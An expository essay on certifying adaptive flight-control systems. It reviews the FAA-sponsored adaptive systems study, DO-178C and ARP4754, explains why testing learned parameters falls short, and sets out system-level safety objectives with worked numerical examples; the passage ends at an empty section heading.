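# Certifying adaptive systems at the system level: characteristics and safety objectives

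## What an adaptive system is and how aircraft systems are certified

An adaptive system changes its own behaviour to keep meeting a goal as the system or its environment changes. The usual example in aviation is an adaptive flight controller, software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces and retunes itself when the aircraft stops responding as its designers expected, for example because an actuator has failed or ice has formed on a wing. Engineers have worked on such controllers since at least the 1960s. Missiles, guided bombs and industrial plants use adaptive control, but civil aviation has been much slower to adopt it. A large part of the reason is certification, the formal finding by a regulator that an aircraft and its equipment meet the safety rules.

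Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) describes this process as based on the idea that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. A controller that retunes itself in flight fits this idea poorly because part of its behaviour comes from what it has learned since it left the factory.

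The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, sponsored a study of this mismatch, and *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. NASA's Langley Research Center carried out the first phase, a survey of machine learning and adaptive control. Honeywell, a maker of aircraft electronics, carried out the second under a subcontract and asked how far the existing standards could cover an adaptive system. The research dates from about 2010 to 2012, although the report is dated 2016. The agreement behind the study appears to have a 2010 number, the first phase's final report is dated February 2012, and the team last looked up its web references in November 2012. The FAA published the report with a notice that the findings are the authors' own and do not constitute FAA policy.

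### What counts as adaptive

Wilkinson and colleagues define an adaptive system as one "that changes behavior based on an active feedback process to achieve a goal" when the system or its environment changes. The environment can be the weather, the aircraft's physical structure, or the computer that runs the program.

In active feedback, a system repeatedly collects measurements, analyses them against its goal, decides what to change and acts on the decision. When deciding, a conventional system picks a response that its designers prepared in advance, whereas an adaptive system works out new values for its own parameters. The adaptive system then applies those values and uses the next round of measurements to judge whether they helped. Wilkinson and colleagues compare this to continuing the design process in the field.

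An ordinary autopilot runs on feedback too, which can confuse matters. It measures the angle of the nose, compares it with the angle the pilot has asked for, and moves the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose) in proportion to the difference:

elevator movement = K × error

The number K is the gain. The autopilot's loop corrects the aircraft without changing K. An adaptive controller has a second loop that tracks how well the first one is working and changes K.

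Gain scheduling uses a table of preset gains chosen by airspeed. An elevator has more effect in fast air, so the controller needs a smaller K at high speed, and it looks up the right value as it flies. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) describes adaptive systems as those that can change their behaviour at runtime, so a gain table might qualify. It does not qualify under the narrower definition, because nothing measures how well the chosen gain is working. If damage halves the elevator's effect while the aircraft flies at 250 knots, the table returns the same K as before, since the airspeed is the same. An adaptive controller would detect the sluggish response and raise K towards double its old value. The narrower definition is more useful for certification, because a gain table has only a few predetermined states, which engineers can check by the standard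 methods.

A neural network that engineers train offline and then freeze is harder to classify. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The companies Goodrich and Barron Associates built one to measure fuel in flight. The conventional gauge used a large table to convert sensor readings into fuel levels. Engineers filled the table from a detailed computer model of the fuel system, because the tanks' odd shape and the sensors' uneven response ruled out a simple formula. The table took up a lot of memory and treated the sensors as independent when they were not. The companies used data from the same model to train a network instead. A training algorithm repeatedly compared the network's answer with the right one and adjusted the weights to reduce the error until it was acceptably small. The engineers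 then switched the algorithm off and fixed the weights.

The gauge had active feedback during training in the laboratory but none in the aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues are a little loose about whether this makes it adaptive. They allow the behaviour change in their definition to happen during design, yet they exclude systems of this kind when they choose one to analyse for certification. A clearer reading is that the training was adaptive and the finished gauge is a frozen system. It stays frozen only if its weights cannot change, so they want developers to show that the means of updating is disabled and the gauge cannot start learning again by accident.

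A controller that adapts only when triggered is still adaptive, even though it looks like a conventional controller most of the time. When triggered, it switches to values that it derived from the measured response of that particular aircraft, not values that an engineer set beforehand. The controller may learn before the trigger, so it helps to distinguish learning from engagement, the moment at which the adaptive part gains influence over the aircraft.

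The simplest case is a controller that adapts all the time, which Wilkinson and colleagues call "fully adaptive". They call a system that adapts only periodically "partially adaptive". With continuous adaptation, the certifier doesn't have to deal with a risky mid-flight switchover, but no one can predict the gains for any part of the flight.

### Why "deterministic" is the wrong word

Engineers often call conventional systems deterministic and adaptive ones nondeterministic. The objectives for the first phase of the FAA study used the same pairing, but Wilkinson and colleagues then dropped both terms.

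In their glossary, a deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and starting state, with no randomness in between. No aircraft system strictly meets this definition, because sensors and electronics are noisy and a program that runs several threads at once may finish a given calculation at a slightly different time in each cycle. Engineers accept this as long as the whole computation finishes before its deadline. In practice, they call a system "deterministic" when the variation is too small to matter. *Determinism and autonomy in the National Airspace System* (Neidhoefer et al., 2007) tries to fix the term by defining ideal and functional determinism separately, and argues that determinism is an important quality for autonomous systems in civil airspace.

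The other trouble is that the word does not separate adaptive systems from the rest. Write x for the inputs to a controller, θ for its learned parameters and e for the measured error. Then the controller computes

output = f(x, θ)

new θ = g(θ, x, e)

and both f and g can be perfectly fixed rules with no randomness in them. Take two aircraft with identical software, flying at the same speed, whose pilots make the same movement of the stick. One of them has spent an hour in icing conditions and the other has not. Their values of θ differ, so they respond differently, and to an observer who sees only the inputs this looks like chance. Give the observer both values of θ and the mystery goes away. (A network that starts out from random weights would bring in real randomness, but a designer can start it from preset ones.)

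For certification, what matters is whether anyone knows θ, because a tester who does not know it cannot say what output to expect. "Nondeterministic" is a poor name for that problem. Wilkinson and colleagues still use the language of determinism in the appendix where they go through the software standard line by line. One of the aims they list there is a "deterministic" and predictable architecture, and they answer that their example controller is deterministic once its initial conditions, including learned values, are fully defined. Developers will probably have to make the same argument to regulators.

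### The example flight controller

Adaptive systems vary so much that Wilkinson and colleagues thought a general assessment infeasible. They instead analysed one representative design, a flight controller that learns on board the aircraft and uses what it has learned only when triggered. They excluded systems that evolve by random mutation and systems that rewrite their own code, because both looked extremely hard to model. The flight controller is the running example from here on, and it has the following parts.

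The adaptive system is built on a controller with a fixed structure and gains that can change. A reference model describes mathematically how the aircraft should respond to each command. A learning element compares the actual response with the reference model's and estimates which gains would make the two match. Engineers class this as supervised learning, meaning learning from examples with known right answers, because the reference model supplies those answers. A vehicle health monitor tracks the condition of the sensors, hydraulics, actuators and control surfaces. A trigger signal puts the learned gains into use. It can come from the pilot, from the health monitor, or from a failure or another abnormal condition.

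Suppose the pilot pulls back on the stick, and the reference model gives a pitch rate of 3 degrees per second after one second, but the aircraft reaches only 1.8. The learning element calculates gains that would close the gap, but the controller keeps its original gains because it hasn't received a trigger. When the health monitor detects falling pressure in the hydraulic line to the elevator, it sends the trigger, and the controller switches to the gains the learning element calculated.

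Wilkinson and colleagues set two safety requirements for this design. The learned parameters must stay within ranges, fixed in advance, that guarantee stability and controllability (the controller's ability to bring the aircraft into any required state). The difference between the intended and actual response must also shrink to nearly zero. Both requirements seem essential to them for any certifiable flight control system, adaptive or not.

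The trigger is open to dispute. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, discussed adaptive control for damaged aircraft in his slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*. He wrote that automated switchover is "impossible to certify in my view" and that pilots would never use a manual one. That would rule out the two main triggers in the example. This is one expert's judgement, and the slides offer no data for it. His concern is understandable, because a false alarm from the health monitor would put untried gains into a healthy aircraft. Rushby thinks full-time adaptation is also difficult to certify. He proposes that a conventional, certified controller take over whenever the adaptive one reaches the edge of a safe region.

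### From regulation to code

The US rules for large airliners, in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, mostly prescribe results. For example, certain oscillations of the nose must be "heavily damped", meaning they die away almost at once. Section 25.1309 sets the safety levels for equipment and systems in general and requires an assessment to show that they are met. Three industry standards cover how to build a flight controller, which the regulations leave out.

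SAE, an engineering standards body, publishes the first two. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, from the functions the aircraft must perform down to the requirements on each piece of hardware and software. ARP4761 covers safety assessment, in which engineers work out what happens if each function fails, how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. They feed the results back into development as further requirements and use them to set an assurance level, which determines how rigorous the later work must be. Worse failures require higher levels. The third standard, DO-178C, comes from RTCA, an aviation standards body. It governs software assurance, the planned work of showing that software meets its requirements and does nothing unintended.

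One requirement of the example controller illustrates the chain (the numbers are invented). The regulation requires the aircraft to stay stable. System engineers show by analysis that it does as long as the learned pitch gain stays between 0.5 and 2.0, and they make that range a system requirement. Safety engineers conclude that the crew could lose control if the gain left this range, so they add a requirement to detect this and fall back to a safe setting, and they assign the highest assurance level. The software team turns all of this into high-level requirements, such as limiting the gain in every computing cycle, and then into low-level requirements that specify the variables and comparisons. Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements, and a compiler turns it into the program that runs on the aircraft.

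At every step the team verifies the new product against the one above it. It also traces links in both directions, so that every requirement is implemented and all the code can be traced to a requirement. Sometimes a design choice creates a requirement that doesn't come from a higher-level one, such as a limit on the numerical precision of the stored gain. The standards call this a derived requirement. The team must send it back to the system and safety engineers, because the software team may not be able to tell whether it is dangerous.

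DO-178C starts from the system requirements and assumes that they are correct and complete, which matters greatly for adaptive systems. If the true safe range in the example were 0.5 to 1.6, a program could meet every objective of the standard and still let the gain rise to 2.0. Finding that mistake is the job of validation, which checks whether the system requirements are the right ones and takes place before the software standard applies.

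### Means of compliance, current editions and credit

None of the three standards is law. A means of compliance is a way of showing the regulator that a design satisfies a regulation, and the FAA issues advisory circulars that identify means it will accept. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) identifies DO-178C as one such means. Developers may use another, but if they use this one they must follow the circular in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows alternatives in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, provided they give an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves them. The developer of an adaptive system who cannot meet an objective in the usual way may therefore propose another way, but must show that it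 is as safe.

Several of these documents have changed since Wilkinson and colleagues did their research.

| Step | Edition in the 2016 report | Edition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation on systems (section 25.1309) | Text before the 2024 amendment | Text as amended in August 2024 |
| System development | ARP4754A (2010) | ARP4754B (December 2023) |
| Safety assessment | ARP4761 (1996) | ARP4761A (December 2023) |
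| Software assurance | DO-178B (1992) and DO-178C (2011) | DO-178C (2011) |

The FAA made the amendment in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2024) describes a system safety assessment as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the systems meet their safety requirements. Three days later, the agency replaced its 1988 circular on section 25.1309 with a new one, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

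SAE revised the system development standard as *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), but the FAA's circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), still listed as active in February 2026, recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A. According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide by the software vendor Jama Software, the FAA treats the old circular as covering the required aspects of the new edition in its issue lists from the first half of 2026, while EASA published guidance on ARP4754B itself in December 2024. The software standard is more settled. The FAA listed its 2017 circular on DO-178C as active in March 2026, and the FAA (2025) listed a possible successor only as a "potential" revision.

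A developer earns certification credit when the regulator accepts a piece of evidence as meeting an objective, in whole or in part. For example, a test showing that the program keeps the pitch gain within its range might earn credit towards one objective of DO-178C. For conventional software, much of the credit comes from such tests. Because testing works poorly for values that a system learns in flight, Wilkinson and colleagues want regulators to give more credit for mathematical analysis, simulation and proof. They also want the software team to receive credit for work the system engineers have already done, for example by using the engineers' mathematical model of the controller directly as the software requirements. They believe the existing framework can accommodate this without major change, though they concede that some of the necessary analysis and modelling tools did not yet exist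 at the time.

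## Why software assurance alone may not be enough

Wilkinson and colleagues want regulators to give more credit for analysis because they think software assurance alone cannot make an adaptive system safe. Their reasons are spread over several chapters and an appendix, but together they form an argument with four premises.

Premise 1: Under DO-178C, developers check code against requirements that they take to be correct and complete.

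Premise 2: An adaptive system's behaviour depends on learned values as well as on its code, and those values depend on the system's history.

Tests cannot cover every value an adaptive system could learn, because the learned values are real numbers. A tester who does not know the learned values also cannot easily say what result to expect.

Premise 4: Measuring how much of the code the tests have run does not measure how many of the learned states they have covered.

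Conclusion: The missing assurance has to come from the system level, from work on the aircraft and its controller as a whole.

Software assurance is still necessary under this argument. As Rushby points out, engineers implement adaptive systems in software, so any means of compliance has to deal with that software.

### Requirements from outside the standard

The first premise is the least controversial because it describes how DO-178C works. A report published by the FAA on the reasoning implicit in DO-178C notes the standard's "foundational reliance" on the system requirements and on a separate safety process.

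This is equally true of conventional software, so the premise does not show that adaptive systems are special. Their requirements, however, may be especially hard to get right. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, calls incomplete or poorly defined requirements the most common reason for software to fail validation testing. Such failures are expensive because teams discover them late and have to repeat design, coding and integration.

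Jacklin, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects more of these mistakes with adaptive controllers. The usual mistake with a conventional controller is to leave out an important flight condition, but with an adaptive one, engineers may have only a rough idea of what to require. They normally specify stability by the gain margin and the phase margin, which are how much the control loop's amplification or lag could grow before the aircraft became unstable. Both measures depend on the controller staying the same. Jacklin also thinks the FAA would want a firm answer to a more basic question, whether the adaptive software is always active or works only when the pilot enables it.

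### Learned values and their history

The second premise follows almost directly from the definition of an adaptive system. Engineers can predict a conventional system's performance, at least roughly, from its configuration and environment. For an adaptive system, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, they also need to know its learning history.

*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the problem by splitting a neural network into two parts: the "engine", a fixed program that calculates an output from the weights, and the learned rules, which the weights contain. A team could verify the engine's implementation to the highest level of DO-178B and present a complete set of evidence for it. But without evidence about the learned rules, the team would not have validated the controller's behaviour, and nobody would know what it was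 going to do.

Alexander and colleagues also suggest defining adaptive systems as those for which conventional safety arguments could be misleading. This definition is awkward for classifying systems, because one must first know whether the argument could mislead. But it identifies a real danger. A full set of DO-178 documents looks like evidence that the controller is safe, but if the controller learns, it may be evidence only that the engine works.

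Wilkinson and colleagues themselves raise an obvious objection, that the code of their example controller is perfectly predictable once someone specifies its full starting state. In the slides *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin (2006) even treats it as reasonable to require that an adaptive controller behave predictably if it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs in the same order. This predictability is useful in the laboratory, where a tester can load a set of learned values, apply an input and compare the output with a calculation.

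But each such test checks only the values the tester loaded. The controller will learn its own values in flight, and an engineer could predict them only by knowing every gust, failure and pilot command along the way. Jacklin notes in his slides that most controllers are deterministic but learn in an environment that is not. He also worries about having to restart a controller in flight. A controller that had learned to compensate for a damaged elevator might restart from its original values with the damage still there, a combination the testers may never have tried.

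### Why tests cannot cover the learned values

In the invented example used earlier, the pitch gain must stay between 0.5 and 2.0. Wilkinson and colleagues say that a real-valued parameter can take infinitely many values even within a limited range. They conclude that no one can show by review, test or conventional analysis that the system meets all its requirements at every value. A digital computer stores only finitely many numbers, though. A common 32-bit format has about 16.8 million values between 0.5 and 2.0, so a tester might be able to check every value of one gain. With several gains there are too many combinations to test, so the conclusion still holds in practice.

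Engineers therefore test a sample. Jacklin describes the usual practice in simulation. They decide what range each parameter can take and pick a few test values within it. They space the values evenly if they know nothing about the parameter, or more closely around the expected value if they have one. Then they simulate every combination. With v test values for each of p parameters, the number of runs is

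runs = v^p

Covering every combination of three parameters at five values each takes 5³ = 125 runs. (Jacklin prints 3⁵, or 243, which swaps the base and exponent.) Ten parameters at five values each take 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 runs. If each run took a minute, one computer would need more than 18 years. Five values per parameter is also a coarse grid. Halving the spacing would require nine values per parameter and about 3.5 billion runs for the ten parameters.

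These figures leave out airspeed, altitude and weight, which already make simulating conventional controllers slow. With the learned parameters added, Jacklin expects that engineers could finish only by spacing the test values so widely that they left large parts of the range unexplored. He does not think that would be acceptable for certification.

Jacklin calls this a variation of the Monte Carlo method, a term that usually refers to drawing test values at random. With random draws, the tester can stop after any number of runs, however many parameters there are, but may miss a small dangerous region. Suppose a controller with ten learned parameters becomes unstable only when all ten lie in the top fifth of their ranges. A random draw hits that region with probability (1/5)¹⁰, or on average once in 9,765,625 runs, which is as many runs as the full grid requires. Real dangerous regions may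 be larger, and a program that searches in the direction of falling stability can find some of them much sooner, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

Ordinary controllers have real-valued states too. An autopilot takes in continuous measurements of speed and attitude, and many autopilots keep a running total of past error, which depends on the history of the flight. Regulators certify autopilots even though no one tests every value of these quantities either.

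This objection is correct but incomplete, and it shows that the third premise needs more argument. A few tests are enough for a conventional controller because engineers can calculate how it will behave in conditions they didn't test. If the aircraft and controller respond linearly, doubling the input doubles the response, so engineers can use a test with an error of 1 degree to predict what happens at 2 degrees. The gain and phase margins then measure how far the real aircraft can differ from their model before it becomes unstable.

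The neural network in the fuel gauge was nonlinear, so good results at two test points did not guarantee a sensible reading between them. Goodrich and Barron Associates checked the network against data not used in training and showed mathematically that the nonlinearities between test points stayed within bounds. They could show this because they had fixed the weights. For a network that keeps learning in flight, a similar proof would have to hold for every set of weights it might reach.

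The usual margins do not help much because they lose their meaning when the gains keep changing, as Jacklin notes. Engineers might still calculate them during steady periods of flight, and can always do so in simulation, one point at a time. The difficulty is that engineers lack an equally well-established way to analyze what happens between tests when the controller itself is changing. The use of real numbers does not by itself make testing inadequate.

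The other half of the premise is that a tester can hardly establish the expected output. Wilkinson and colleagues say this is because the system's exact state has evolved through learning and is "unobservable, and, therefore, unknown". That is too strong for a laboratory, where a tester can usually read the learned values from the computer's memory. But reading them does not settle whether they are correct because, as Jacklin points out, a learning problem may have several correct sets of weights, or none.

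One way this happens is that two sensors measure the same thing, such as two accelerometers some distance apart on a wing. Suppose that a very simple network adds up their readings, each multiplied by a learned weight:

output = w₁ × reading₁ + w₂ × reading₂

Suppose two sensors both read 2 and the correct output, a weighted sum of the readings, is also 2. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give this output. A tester has no grounds for calling any of them wrong, because all three give identical results in every test with healthy sensors. If the first sensor then fails and reads 0, the outputs are 0, 2 and 1 respectively. The tester would need to know which weights the aircraft had learned to say which output to expect.

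The expected result can also depend on when the test takes place. Wilkinson and colleagues mention that a controller may still be converging or may already have settled, and a tester has to allow for both.

### Code coverage and learned states

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. DO-178C requires stricter coverage at higher assurance levels. The simplest criterion is that the tests run every statement. A stricter one is that they produce every outcome of every decision. At the highest level, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Gaps in coverage can reveal missing requirements, code that can never run, or unintended functions.

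None of this tells the team much about learned values. Take a program that limits the pitch gain and then uses it:

if gain > 2.0, set gain to 2.0

elevator movement = gain × error

Two tests, one with a gain of 1.0 and one with a gain of 2.5, run both lines and produce both outcomes of the decision, which satisfies even the strictest coverage measure. Suppose again that the true limit is 1.6. The second test runs with the gain limited to 2.0, well into the unsafe range. It still passes because the program does exactly what the requirement specifies, so the team has full coverage and no sign of a problem.

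The mismatch is greater with a neural network. The program performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the weights are, so a few tests may run nearly all of it. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore judged structural coverage insufficient to measure how completely a team has examined the learned state space. They wanted a similar measure for learned states, and a way to divide those states into a few groups within which the system behaves alike, as testers already do with ordinary inputs. They knew of no technique for either.

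DO-178C has objectives for data that can determine what a program does. The team must verify that parameter data items, which are files of values a program reads when it runs, are correct and complete. The learned gains are, in a sense, a file of this kind. But a team can check an ordinary parameter file because its values are final before the flight, whereas an adaptive controller keeps changing its gains during the flight.

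### Two audits of DO-178

Two groups of researchers have gone through the standard to see where adaptive software would run into special trouble. Jacklin condensed DO-178B into 25 guideline topics and marked six as harder for adaptive systems:

- defining the performance requirements
- defining the software requirements, including derived ones
- the software verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
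- the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which the developer explains to the regulator how it will comply
- the software life cycle data, meaning the records of development.

The plan and the records are on the list partly because they depend on the other four and partly because engineers have no well-established procedures for designing and testing adaptive systems. According to Jacklin, controller engineers tend to go straight from a first analysis to a desktop simulation and try one fix after another until something works. They then document the design that worked, but not the failed attempts. More information is lost this way with adaptive controllers because they are more complex. This approach also conflicts with DO-178B, under which the team should define its tests before it writes any code.

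Jacklin considers the other 19 topics no harder for adaptive systems than for conventional software, although he notes that the safety assessment becomes more complex. The proportion of harder topics, six out of 25, does not mean much, because he drew up the list himself and merged similar parts of the standard, and because a topic such as software requirements matters far more than one such as problem reports.

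Wilkinson and colleagues go into more detail in Appendix C of their report, where they group the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C and explain each group's purpose and why its objectives would be difficult to meet for the example flight controller. For instance, testing the controller requires normal cases for all possible inputs and learned states, plus a set of abnormal cases thorough enough to expose unintended functions.

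Worst-case resource use is also harder to determine for adaptive systems. The development team must show that a flight control program will finish each calculation on time and fit into the available memory, even in the worst case. If the amount of computation depends on what the system has learned, the team must find the learned state that requires the most computation before it can measure worst-case use. Some neural networks add neurons as they learn and could eventually have too many to process in the time available.

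The team can still trace each requirement to a piece of code, but it is difficult to show that these links account for everything the system may learn to do, and that the system will do nothing else. Similarly, engineers who review the software requirements may not be able to tell whether the software preserves the stability that the system engineers established.

In the appendix, Wilkinson and colleagues report no added difficulty for five entries, but they are definite about only one, producing the executable program and integrating it into the flight computer. They hedge the other four with phrases such as "possibly no more difficult". Two of those four are still easy to understand. Coding standards govern the text of the program, which learning does not change in this controller. Partitioning prevents one program from interfering with another on the same computer, and it should work whatever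 values the controller has learned. The other two concern the output of software integration and the checking of test results.

| Topic | 2008 audit | 2016 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the software requirements | Harder | Harder |
| Devising test cases | Harder | Harder |
| Tracing requirements to code | No harder | Harder |
| Qualifying software tools | No harder | Harder |
| Following coding standards | No harder | Perhaps no harder |
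| Producing the executable program | No harder | No harder |

Jacklin and Wilkinson and colleagues probably disagree over traceability because they ask different questions. Jacklin lists a document that the developer must provide, and an adaptive system makes it no harder to write one. Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether the links in that document prove that the requirements are complete. They also foresee difficulty in qualifying tools that generate adaptive code or are said to simulate all of its behaviour, yet elsewhere they see no need to change the guidance on tool qualification. Both statements can be true, since the guidance may be sound even if these tools have difficulty meeting it.

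Both audits rest on expert judgement, and neither involved an attempt to get a controller certified. Wilkinson and colleagues also lacked the resources to finish theirs, and they could not decide whether some objectives posed a special difficulty. The number of entries on either side therefore deserves little weight. It is more telling that both audits single out the requirements and the test cases.

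### Can developers already meet the standard?

Some developers of airborne software would reject the audits. Jacklin reports their view that existing methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B for adaptive software too, citing a 2005 conference talk by V. Santhanam. He grants that a developer could write all the required documents, but replies that DO-178B contains no measure of whether the plans in them are good enough. The FAA and a designated engineering representative, who works out the certification process with the agency, have to decide that. Since the FAA had never certified an adaptive flight controller for civil airspace, they would have had no earlier case to compare the plans with.

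Rushby argues that standards such as DO-178B work well in conservative fields because they are based on experience with earlier systems. He expects them to work less well in fields where technology changes faster than experience can accumulate.

Still, every new technology lacks precedent, and the first approval would partly solve that problem. The point about the engine and its learned rules is a better answer to the developers. Even if they are right that a team can meet every objective with the methods it already has, the regulator would know that the code matches its requirements but not how the controller behaves after an hour of learning in icing conditions. The developers would have shown that DO-178 is no obstacle to an adaptive system, but not that it is sufficient. The objectives that a team can meet too easily, such as code coverage, are therefore at least as worrying as the ones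 it struggles with.

### From the premises to the system level

The premises show that something is missing, but not that it has to come from the system level. If someone invented a good coverage measure for learned states, for example, it would close part of the gap within software assurance. The case for the system level also rests on the fact that the missing knowledge is mostly about the aircraft. Whether a pitch gain of 1.8 is safe depends on the airframe, the actuators and the speed of the air over the tail. A programmer cannot find that out by studying the code, so only the system engineers can determine the safe range.

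Wilkinson and colleagues reach essentially this conclusion. They call for additional work at the system level, including constraints on the architecture and on the permitted adaptation, and they consider the difficulty of testing "insuperable unless guided by analysis". Their approach suits the way certification already works. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that regulators certify aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

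Certifying an adaptive system at the system level also depends more on the requirements than certifying a conventional system does. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have no known criterion for reliably judging when their requirements are complete. They therefore expect teams to go back and forth between the system and the software as new requirements emerge.

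## What it means to certify at the system level

Certifying an adaptive system at the system level means deciding what must be true of the aircraft and its controller together, showing by analysis that the design makes it true, and then checking the software against the result of that analysis. Wilkinson and colleagues use five easily confused terms for the parts of this work. The example flight controller, whose learned pitch gain must stay between 0.5 and 2.0, helps to tell them apart.

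- A characteristic is a feature of the whole system that matters to its approval, such as stability.
- An objective states what the developers must ensure, here that the aircraft stays stable while the controller learns.
- A property is what is true once they have met the objective. The aircraft returns to its intended pitch after a gust, whatever gain the controller has learned.
- A constraint is a limit on the architecture or on the permitted adaptation. The learned gain may not leave the range from 0.5 to 2.0.
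- A requirement is a statement that someone can verify: "The controller shall use a pitch gain between 0.5 and 2.0 in every computing cycle."

The property about gusts is not yet a requirement because it leaves out the gust's strength and how soon the aircraft must recover. Wilkinson and colleagues follow ARP4754A, the system development standard, in treating a requirement as valid only if there is a way to verify it. A team therefore has to think about how to verify requirements while writing them.

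They are less clear about whether properties or constraints come first. In one chapter the constraints produce the properties, but in their recommendations the properties determine the constraints. Both probably happen. Engineers who want stability choose a range of gains that provides it, and that range then gives the system another property, such as a limit on how far the elevator can move for a given error.

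### How it differs from flight testing and from software assurance

Regulators already certify components only as part of a whole aircraft or engine. According to Rushby (2008) in *Safety Cases for Certification*, they do this because the interactions between components matter, and nobody knows how to certify the components separately and combine the results.

Flying the finished aircraft is not enough to certify a controller that learns. If the gain stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 during 100 hours of test flights, the flights would give no direct evidence about how the aircraft behaves at a gain of 1.9. Most system-level work takes place before the aircraft is built, and it produces requirements and the analysis behind them. Wilkinson and colleagues still want tests, including flight tests, as one of several layers of verification.

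They also keep software assurance, because a correct range of gains is useless if the program applies the limit after it has moved the elevator. They consider DO-178B inadequate for adaptive systems but want developers to follow DO-178C with its supplements. These extend the standard to techniques such as mathematical proof, so analysis can replace some of the testing.

Rushby argues that DO-178B "is about correctness, not safety". Developers analyse a system's hazards from an informal description, then require the program to match that description exactly so that it introduces no new hazards. Rushby would instead have them check whether the program preserves safety. If a programmer limited the gain to 1.9 by mistake, the program would fail a correctness check but could pass a safety check. Wilkinson and colleagues keep the correctness check and focus on making sure the requirements are safe,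 which is more conservative and easier to fit into current practice.

### The three steps and the five objectives

The strategy starts with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. By building it, the developers work out which safety objectives apply to their system and which properties would satisfy them.

System engineers then derive safety requirements from those properties. The requirements must cover at least when adaptation may engage, which values the system may learn, and how it detects a forbidden value and falls back to something safe. Wilkinson and colleagues want each learned parameter kept within a "known and verifiable range".

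The last step is software assurance to the latest standards. The software team shows that the program implements the requirements and that the safety properties still hold in the code.

For the example controller, Wilkinson and colleagues arrived at five objectives.

| Objective | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Ensure stability and convergence during development | Developers show in advance that the aircraft stays stable and that the tracking error and the learned gains settle |
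| 2. Ensure both during operation | The same holds in flight, and the system recovers if it stops holding |
| 3. Control only when appropriate | The adaptive part influences the aircraft only in the conditions intended for it |
| 4. Prevent harmful transients | Engaging or disengaging the adaptive part causes no dangerous jolt |
| 5. Do not learn from noise | The learned gains do not drift when the measurements contain nothing useful |

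Developers would meet objective 1 mainly with mathematical proofs and objective 2 with runtime monitors. For the other three they would use engagement rules, gradual changeovers and pauses in learning. Wilkinson and colleagues list the development activities for all five under objective 1, so the objectives are more like results of one design effort than separate jobs.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect their recommendations to apply more widely, but the list is also specific to this controller. The developers of an adaptive fuel gauge, for example, would worry more about accuracy than about the stability of the aircraft, because the gauge would not steer it.

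### Following one property down to the code

Take the property that each learned gain stays within a verified range. Someone first has to verify the range, and a very simple model of the aircraft (with invented numbers) shows how. Suppose that in each control step the pitch error changes according to

next error = (1 − cK) × error

where K is the learned gain and c measures how strongly the elevator acts on the error. Flight data give c = 0.8, and the system engineers want the error to shrink to 60 percent of its previous size or less in every step. This happens when 1 − 0.8K lies between −0.6 and 0.6, which means that K lies between 0.5 and 2.0.

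The calculation covers every gain in the range, including those that nobody will ever test. It also holds if the gain changes between steps, because each step shrinks the error regardless of what happened before. A real aircraft has several linked motions, so switching among gains that are each stable can make it unstable, and engineers need stronger methods.

The system engineers now write their requirement: whenever the adaptive part has influence, the controller shall use a pitch gain between 0.5 and 2.0, and it shall return to the original gain if the learned one falls outside. The software requirement adds the timing. The program shall make this check in every computing cycle, before it calculates the elevator movement. A programmer might write:

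if gain > 2.0 or gain < 0.5, set gain to the original gain

elevator movement = gain × error

The proof seems short. The program keeps the learned gain if it is inside the allowed range and otherwise replaces it with the original gain, say 1.0, which is inside the range. The elevator therefore never moves according to a gain outside the range.

But the proof is missing a case. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for the result of an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so the checks for gains above 2.0 or below 0.5 don't catch it, and the program passes it on to the elevator. Tests with gains of 2.5, 0.2 and 1.0 would satisfy the strictest measure of code coverage without revealing the fault. An automatic prover that models the computer's arithmetic accurately would fail to complete the proof and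 could report the special value as a counterexample. The programmer can then reverse the check, so that the program keeps the learned gain only if it is at least 0.5 and at most 2.0, and otherwise uses the original.

DO-178C requires developers to trace requirements to code, and *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes the difficulty of doing this in a model with millions of learned parameters. This chain avoids the problem because developers can trace requirements to the range check, which is ordinary code. However, they show only that the learned gain cannot do a certain kind of harm, not that it is a good one. Rushby recommends much the same approach for controllers that adapt full-time. If developers can prove that the controller is safe with any learned values, learning affects only its performance.

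A fixed range can also hinder useful adaptation. If damage leaves the elevator with a fifth of its effect, c falls to 0.16, and the gain would have to be between 2.5 and 10 to shrink the error as fast as the engineers wanted. With the gain limited to 2.0, the aircraft remains stable but recovers more slowly, because 68 percent of the error remains after each step. Alexander and colleagues saw a similar problem with limits on individual actuators, and assumed that developers would have to limit the aircraft's motion instead to keep the benefit of adaptive control. Limits on motion would give the controller more freedom to deal with damage, but they are harder to verify than limits on parameters.

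### What models and proofs add

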